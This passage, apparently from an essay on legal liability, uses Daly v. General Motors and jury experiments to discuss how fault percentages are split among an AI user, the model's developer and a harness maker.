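Critics have long said that juries make these percentages up. *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) concerned a driver who died after his car hit a barrier and he was thrown out through the door. His family blamed a defective door latch, and General Motors offered evidence that he had been drunk and had not used his seat belt or locked the door. The Supreme Court of California held that juries could weigh a driver's carelessness against a defect in the manufacturer's product. Justice Jefferson dissented, arguing that a defect and a careless act have nothing in common to compare, so the jury would be guessing.

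That is close to Sober's objection to dividing Jane's height, and it is correct about causation. The majority replied that the percentage is not a measurement. It suggested that "equitable apportionment" might be a better name for the result than "comparative fault", and it thought a fair outcome was worth some loss of logical neatness. The alternatives are no more precise. Under the older American rule for negligence, an injured person who was even slightly careless usually recovered nothing, which also divides the loss, into 0% and 100%.

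A percentage can also be unreasonable even though no fact makes 60% right for the developer and 55% wrong. A jury that assigned 5% to a developer who knew about a danger and hid it, and 95% to a user who had no way of knowing, would have ignored the factors it was supposed to weigh, and a judge could set its verdict aside. Under joint and several liability, the exact figures matter less to an injured third party, who can recover the full amount whatever the percentages are. Any error then falls on the defendants when they divide the payment among themselves.

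The vignette experiments raise a harder problem than imprecision. If juries behave like Carro and Lagnado's participants, a user's percentage could fall because the plaintiff's lawyer names the model's developer and the harness's maker as separate defendants, even though the user did the same thing. A list of factors doesn't prevent that. A judge could reduce the risk by asking the jury to compare the user with all the companies together before dividing the companies' share among them.
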